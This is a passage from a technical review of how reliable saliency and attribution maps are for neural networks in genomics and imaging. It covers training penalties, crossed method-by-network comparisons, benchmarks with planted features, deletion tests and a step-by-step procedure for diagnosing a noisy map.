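Adversarial training made the maps sparser but did not clearly make the gradient more faithful. The blur improved stability while keeping most of the sparsity, though measured instability stayed above that of ordinary training. Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off between sparsity and stability measured this way. Part of the trade-off may come from the measure, which divides by the change in the network's logits. A robust network's logits change less, which raises its instability score. When they added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, the adversarially trained networks had more stable maps than the ordinary ones, and the blur helped further.

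They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with the blur. In a direct comparison, 58% found the map from the network with the blur easiest to understand, and 15% chose the ordinary network's map. But the more trusted networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in this study. The ratings are evidence that people prefer clean maps, but not that clean maps help them judge when a network is right.

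A network's design can also make its maps cleaner without adversarial training. In *ConwayNet* (2026), active units suppress their neighbours (lateral inhibition). On MNIST, the average gradient was 13 times as large on the digit as on the background, compared with about three times in a plain network. However, resistance to random noise does not guarantee a clean map. Another design kept most of the first design's added resistance to image noise, but its gradient was only about 1.1 times as large on the digit as on the background.

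### Penalties on the map

A more direct approach is to penalise messy maps during training. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) do this for DNA in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*. Their starting point is that motifs are usually at least six or seven letters long, so scores that jump up and down over shorter distances are probably noise. The total loss is

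L = prediction loss + λ · map penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each training step, the method computes a gradient map and uses a Fourier transform to split it into slow and fast waves along the sequence. If mᵢ is the share of wave i in the total, the penalty is

map penalty = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 for slow waves and smaller for fast ones. If slow waves make up 70% of a map and the remaining 30% have a weight of 0.4, the penalty is 1 − 0.70 − (0.30 × 0.4) = 0.18. The position and number of motifs have little effect on the penalty.

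Tseng and colleagues tested the penalty on binding data for several proteins and on accessible DNA. The penalty made maps from different seeds more alike and slightly improved the accuracy of the networks that made yes-or-no predictions. For the protein SPI1, accuracy on test data rose from 88.0% to 88.3%. In synthetic sequences with planted SPI1 motifs, the share of the total score that fell on the motifs rose from 22% to 66%.

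They also compared it with other penalties on SPI1 networks. The map score below measures how well the highest-scoring letters coincide with measured binding regions, and higher is better. The smoothness penalty discourages differences between neighbouring scores, and the sparsity penalty favours maps with few high scores. Both come from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019).

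| Penalty | Map score | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.595 | Starting point |
| L2, on the weights | 0.585 | Better than with the Fourier penalty |
| Fourier | 0.616 | Better than with no penalty |
| Smoothness | 0.616, or 0.601 after tuning | Worse than with the Fourier penalty |
| Sparsity | 0.619, or 0.597 after tuning | Worse than with the Fourier penalty |

The L2 penalty improved predictions most but made the maps worse, so greater accuracy again did not bring better maps. Labelson and colleagues had better results with conventional regularisation, so the effect probably depends on the task and the tuning. The smoothness and sparsity penalties work against accurate prediction because they also discourage real motifs. The smoothness penalty discourages the jump in scores at the edge of every motif, and the sparsity penalty favours a map with just one high-scoring letter.

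### Neater or better understood?

A penalty on the map can make it neater without changing the network's output for any real sequence. Suppose a position holds a C that adds 2 to the logit, while A, G and T would add nothing. The gradient for A, C, G and T is (0, 2, 0, 0), so gradient × input gives the C a score of 2. Training could add the term −2(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the logit, which is 0 for every real sequence. The gradient becomes (−2, 0, −2, −2) and the score falls to 0, but replacing the C still lowers the logit by 2. The neater map hides this effect, which in silico mutagenesis would reveal.

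There is good evidence that the Fourier penalty does more than this. Networks trained with it seem to have learned more of the right patterns. Tseng and colleagues applied the penalty to gradients but judged the results with DeepSHAP, so the improvement carried over to a different method. They also compared the maps with separate laboratory measurements of where the proteins Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 bind. In networks that predict the detailed shape of the binding signal, the penalty raised the share of the score inside the measured binding sites from 69% to 79%. The researchers also used the maps to find two known Nanog motifs that they had missed without the penalty.

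But the penalty also influences which patterns a network can learn. In one simulation, Tseng and colleagues gave the sequences that bind SPI1 up to four percentage points more G and C in the background. This difference was informative, and ordinary networks relied on it more as it grew, but networks with the penalty largely ignored it. That is useful if the difference is an accident of the data. If the overall share of G and C really affected binding, though, the penalty could hide that effect from the map. A biologist who finds only short motifs in such a map therefore can't rule out broader effects.

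If a team keeps using an ordinary network because it is more accurate, the clean map from an adversarially trained copy does not explain that network's predictions.

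## Testing whether the method or the network causes the noise

A cleaner map from a retrained network suggests that the old network caused the noise, but a better method might have improved the old network's map just as much. Researchers can separate these explanations by applying several methods to several networks and comparing every map with a known answer.

### Several methods on several networks

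The table below uses invented numbers. Two networks, A and B, classify synthetic DNA equally well, and each has a gradient × input map and an in silico mutagenesis map. Each percentage is the share of a map's total score that falls on the planted motifs. The method effect is the average gain from switching to mutagenesis, and the network effect is the average gain from switching to network B. The joint effect is a mixed difference, the gain from mutagenesis on B minus the gain on A.

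| Cause of the noise (invented data) | A, gradient | A, mutagenesis | B, gradient | B, mutagenesis | Method effect | Network effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient method | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The gradient on network A only | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 15 | −30 |
| A mixture | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

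The gradient map of network A has the same 40% in every row, so a researcher with only this map can't tell which row applies. Testing more sequences would only measure the 40% more precisely. Adding mutagenesis on network A doesn't distinguish a bad method from a bad combination, because both give 40% and 70%, and adding the gradient map of network B doesn't distinguish a bad network from a bad combination for the same reason. Telling the rows apart takes all four maps. If the gradient fails only on network A, perhaps because A saturates and B does not, then changing either the method or the network will fix the map.

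Each kind of network also needs to be trained with several seeds. If the four percentages vary independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the joint effect measured with one seed has a standard deviation of 20 points, as large as the joint effect in the last row. Averaging over 16 seeds reduces that standard deviation to 5 points.

Even a clear network effect doesn't prove representation noise, because all the methods might fail on network A for the same reason. If they all used gradients, stray gradients could spoil every map. At least one method should rely only on predictions for real inputs, such as in silico mutagenesis. Koo and Ploenzke's study of exponential activations, which applied four methods to many networks, met this condition.

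### Knowing what the network uses

The correct attribution map is hard to establish for real photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes it as ill-defined, because a network may rely on shortcuts that no person would think of. The paper instead places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, so that the background can't be used to predict the class.

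But a network may ignore some of the features researchers plant in its training images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave out the central objects, and researchers who compared it with the planted features would wrongly count the omission as an error.

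Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to others, even when they were close together and had similar colours, which in this network can only be an error of the method.

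Networks with hand-set weights can also reveal joint effects. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each detect a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule, and the networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. Each network came in two versions that differ only in their final step. One outputs the strongest match found anywhere in the molecule, and the other combines all the matches into an output that saturates at 1.

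The two versions classify equally well, but different attribution methods work better on each. The gradient and gradient × input did well on the version with the strongest match and very badly on the version that saturates. Integrated Gradients did better on the version that saturates, where it ranked the motif's atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs, compared with only one on the version with the strongest match. A benchmark with only one of these versions would have given a misleading ranking of the methods.

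Matuszek and colleagues also traced individual errors to their source. In one molecule, Integrated Gradients gave a carbon atom outside the motif a higher score than some atoms inside it, although scaling that atom up from zero never changed the saturating output. The atom did strengthen activity inside the network, which produced a positive gradient partway along the path from the reference, where the output had not yet saturated. They could also spread the scores over much of the molecule by adding redundant calculations that left every prediction for a real molecule unchanged. They caution that hand-built networks show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

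The method and the network also have a joint effect in trained image networks. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a grid and measured how much of the positive score fell on the photograph of the class in question. They then blurred the finished maps, whereas SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs. Blurring improved Integrated Gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet18, but it improved gradient × input only on VGG11. They suspected that the difference came from batch normalisation, which ResNet18 has and VGG11 lacks. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring did not improve gradient × input.

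In another version of the test, Rao and colleagues cut the connections between each photograph and the outputs for the other three, so any score on a disconnected photograph must be wrong. Gradient-based methods passed almost perfectly, but this is little evidence of their quality because the gradient on a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Grad-CAM failed when the grid contained two photographs of the same class, because it marked both although only one could affect the output.

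The same experiments show that an apparent difference between methods can come from how much of the network each one explains. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers, while gradient methods explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the same late layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input located objects about as well as Grad-CAM.

### Choosing networks by the consistency of their maps

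Without planted features, researchers need another way to tell which networks have good maps. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, proposed two scores for this and checked them on synthetic DNA, where they knew the answer. They trained 390 networks that differed in regularisation, first-layer units (ReLU or exponential) and random starting weights. Of these, 327 had an AUROC above 0.97.

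For each of the 327 networks, they divided the average score on the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This measure of map quality did not correlate with accuracy on test data, in line with the results of Labelson and colleagues.

Both of the proposed consistency scores assume that real motifs recur across sequences and noise does not. The word score takes the top 10% of positions in each map, extends each stretch slightly and counts the six-letter words it contains. It then compares the frequency pᵢ of each word with its frequency qᵢ in the full sequences:

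word score = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose there were only four possible words, each making up 25% of the full sequences. If each also makes up 25% of the high-scoring stretches, the word score is 0. If one word makes up 70% of those stretches and the others 10% each, the score is 0.45.

The direction score uses the attribution scores for all four letters at each position. Majdandzic and colleagues subtract the mean of these four scores, average over three neighbouring positions, and treat the result as an arrow in three-dimensional space. Arrows from a recurring motif point in similar directions and form clusters. The direction score is high when these clusters are much sharper than in a blurred version of the same distribution.

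The table shows averages for some of the networks without batch normalisation. The spectral penalty limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input.

| Training and first layer | AUROC | Map quality | Word score | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 0.974 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary, exponential | 0.976 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 0.973 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
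| Noise added to inputs, ReLU | 0.982 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Noise added to inputs, exponential | 0.980 | 2.49 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| Spectral penalty, ReLU | 0.983 | 1.57 | 1.34 | 0.49 |

Adversarial training, which tends to give cleaner maps for images, gave the worst map quality here.

Majdandzic and colleagues report that consistency generally tracks map quality, but not exactly. Across the averages for all 26 training recipes, the rank correlation with map quality is about 0.8 for the direction score and 0.4 for the word score. But the direction score's correlation comes mainly from separating exponential networks from ReLU networks. Among the 13 ReLU recipes, its correlation is close to zero, while the word score's is about 0.7, so neither score seems safe to use alone.

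They also applied the scores to 26 existing networks that predict which DNA is accessible in human cells. The networks that predicted best did not have the most consistent maps. The networks with higher consistency scores seemed to show known motifs more clearly, but that was a judgement by eye.

Consistency scores can be misleading. If a motif matters only next to another motif, its attribution scores will correctly vary between sequences, but the network will look inconsistent. A network that has learned a few motifs well can also get a higher consistency score than one that has learned many. When a network predicts many things at once, consistency scores can be less sensitive because there are so many important patterns.

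When the correct attributions aren't known, researchers could fill a table of methods and networks with consistency scores. But a method might score well because it repeats the same error everywhere, so the scores are best for comparing networks with the method held fixed.

### Planted genetic variants

In December 2025, Reynolds and Pan published their benchmark on networks that predict height, using data from about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank. They compared the gradient, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. Of the 400 artificial variants, 300 were additive, dominant or recessive. Most people have two copies of each variant position. An additive variant's effect on height grows with each copy, a dominant variant has the same effect with one copy as with two, and a recessive variant has an effect only with two copies. The other 100 variants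 formed 50 interacting pairs, in which neither variant had much effect alone.

The table shows the share of artificial variants that each method ranked in the top 1% of more than half a million variants. All the methods found every additive variant. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT performed nearly the same as Integrated Gradients. The linear scan is the standard genetic analysis, which tests one variant at a time without a neural network.

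| Method | Dominant | Recessive | In interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Linear scan | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the maps came from the same network, so the rise from 0.39 to 0.99 for dominant variants is due to the method. The network had learned these variants, and Integrated Gradients ranked most of them too low.

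The reason may lie mostly in how Integrated Gradients uses its reference, rather than in irregular gradients. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the reference, which in this study was the most common genotype at each position. Only 10–14% of people carried each dominant variant, so everyone else scored exactly zero for it, which lowered the average. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, so the difference is almost never zero. This would also explain why SmoothGrad hardly changed the plain gradient, which does not involve this multiplication.

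Every method found about 20% of the variants in interacting pairs, far more than the 1% expected by chance, so the network had learned something about them. The methods may have missed the other 80% because the network did not learn them or because none of these methods scores pairs. Reynolds and Pan used only one network for this test, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Measuring pair scores on the planted pairs would help.

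To estimate false alarms, they trained another network with a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling the genotypes among people. A decoy has no connection with height, so the number of decoys near the top of the ranking indicates how many useless real variants are there too:

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group / real variants in the top group)

In the top 1%, precision was 0.92 for the gradient and 0.77 for Integrated Gradients. About 900 of the gradient's 11,703 highest-ranked variants were decoys, compared with about 2,200 for Integrated Gradients. Adding SmoothGrad raised the precision of Integrated Gradients to 0.85. However, a useless real variant can get a high score if it is correlated with a useful one. The decoys may not fully reflect this, because shuffling removes some of the correlations between variants.

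### Planted image features

For images, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted triggers, small patches that make a network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. It applied 16 attribution methods to the networks ResNet50 and VGG19 and correlated each map with the patch's true position over 100 images. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat a simple edge detector.

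Most methods did poorly on both networks, so a peculiarity of one network is unlikely to explain the results. But the test suits occlusion, which covers one compact area at a time. According to the paper, occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features. The test also assumes that the whole patch matters. If a network recognised the patch by one corner, a map that marked only that corner would be faithful but would correlate poorly with the patch's full area.

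Other benchmarks rely on features that predict the label. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) compared pairs of networks for which the relative importance of a feature was supposed to be known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that a network may ignore a predictive feature if something else in the image predicts the label just as well.

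Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict the labels. They then changed every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network with more than 95% accuracy on new images must be using the change. About 70 of their 100 networks reached that level.

Nearly all of the score should then fall on the altered region, but none of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of its score there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark when it was present but did worse on images where its absence was the reason for the answer. Less visible changes were no easier to find, although people would most need help with those.

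A similar experiment used beer reviews in which only the articles predicted the label, with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. People often read a network's attention weights as importance scores. The network was more than 97% accurate, but articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

### Removing features, with and without retraining

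Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore the highest-scoring features first and record the network's confidence after each step. They work on any existing network, whereas tests with planted features require a specially trained one, and they don't require knowing the correct attribution in advance.

A deletion test can reject a correct map when features can replace each other, as in the OR function. Zhou and colleagues point out that whichever feature the test removes first will seem useless.

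The altered images are also unlike the training data. If confidence falls after the test blacks out part of a photograph, the cause may be the missing content or the black shape. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this problem in their hand-built network by adding channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design. They concluded that tests based on such changes are unreliable. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* reduces the problem by corrupting high-scoring and low-scoring genetic variants separately and comparing how fast accuracy falls. Both sets of inputs are unnatural, so the difference between the two results is more informative than either result alone.

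Kim and colleagues used remove-and-retrain tests, known as ROAR, for RectGrad. These tests avoid unfamiliar inputs because the new network trains on images with the same blank areas, but they no longer measure the original network. If the original network used only x₁, and x₂ carries the same information, a network trained without x₁ will use x₂ and be just as accurate, so a map that correctly gave the whole score to x₁ would fail the test. Retraining can also take too much computation, and Reynolds and Pan ruled it out for their half a million variants.

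A breast MRI study from September 2026 shows how much a deletion test depends on its details. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps of a vision transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways: by making them black or white, by filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, or by excluding them from the transformer's attention calculation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for five of the rankings, where lower is better:

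| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches are replaced with black, all the rankings look about as good as random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. Excluding patches from attention instead separated every method in the table from random order. The best two methods also swapped places depending on the replacement, but the differences between them are too small to mean much with only 116 test scans.

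Poolpol and colleagues prefer excluding patches from attention because it adds no artificial content. But this works only for transformers, and a scan with half its patches missing is still unlike a complete one. The network was also right only 57% of the time. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network.

They found another problem when comparing methods that explain a particular class with methods that give one map for all classes. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes worsened the deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, so part of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over attention maps comes from being given the class to explain. In a crossed table, this would look like a method effect, although the two kinds of map explain different things.

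### A procedure for one noisy map

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before analysing a real network, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. If the method passes, the following steps can help explain a suspicious score, such as a high gradient × input score on the C at position 11 of GATTGCATGCCA.

1. Change the feature directly. Replace the C with A, G and T and record the predictions, then repeat this with other letters around it. Averages over many sequences, as in the global importance analysis of Koo and Ploenzke, show whether the effect is general. If the prediction changes about as much as the map implies, the network does respond to the C, and a better method should not remove the score. If nothing changes, method noise is likely, but another letter may be hiding the effect. For a 12-letter sequence, ruling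 this out completely takes 4¹², or about 17 million, predictions. For 200 letters it is impossible.

2. Change the method and keep the network. Sarpong and Commey match common failures with remedies, such as averaging along a path for saturation and realistic changes for methods that leave the data. The new method should not share the suspected weakness of the old one. If the score disappears and the direct changes had no effect, the old method probably caused it. If the score disappears although the direct changes did have an effect, the new method has missed something. Agreement between related methods is weak evidence. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation performed comparably on 60 failures of language models, but two such similar methods may share errors.

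3. Change the seed. Retrain the network about ten times, and repeat both the map and the direct changes each time. If the C affects the prediction in only a few networks, its role is peculiar to those networks. It may be representation noise or one of several features that can replace each other. If the direct effect is the same in all the networks but the map's score varies, the method is probably picking up slopes that don't matter for real sequences.

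4. Change the training. If sequences that bind the protein often have a C near the end, balance the training data so that this is no longer true, or try another activation function or form of regularisation. If the effect of the C disappears and accuracy holds on new data without the imbalance, the original network had probably learned an accident of its training set. If accuracy falls, the C may carry real information, or the new training may simply be worse.

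5. Test pairs. Changing the C together with each of the other 11 letters takes 99 double mutants. A clear interaction means that the score may be one letter's share of a joint effect. It can also explain why changing the C alone did nothing in the first step, in which case the verdict of method noise was wrong. If all the pair scores are zero, effects that need three or more letters are still possible.

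These steps work best for DNA, where replacing one letter with another gives a valid sequence. A patch of an image has no such natural replacement. If covering it changes the prediction, the network may be responding to the cover. Trying several kinds of cover helps, but if they give different results, there may be no way to tell which one shows the effect of removing the content.

Another case remains unresolved even for DNA. If the C affects the prediction in every network, under every kind of training and with every method, its score is not method noise. But all the networks learned from the same data, so they may all have learned the same accidental pattern. Distinguishing such a pattern from real biology requires data from another source or a laboratory experiment that changes the C and measures whether the protein still binds.
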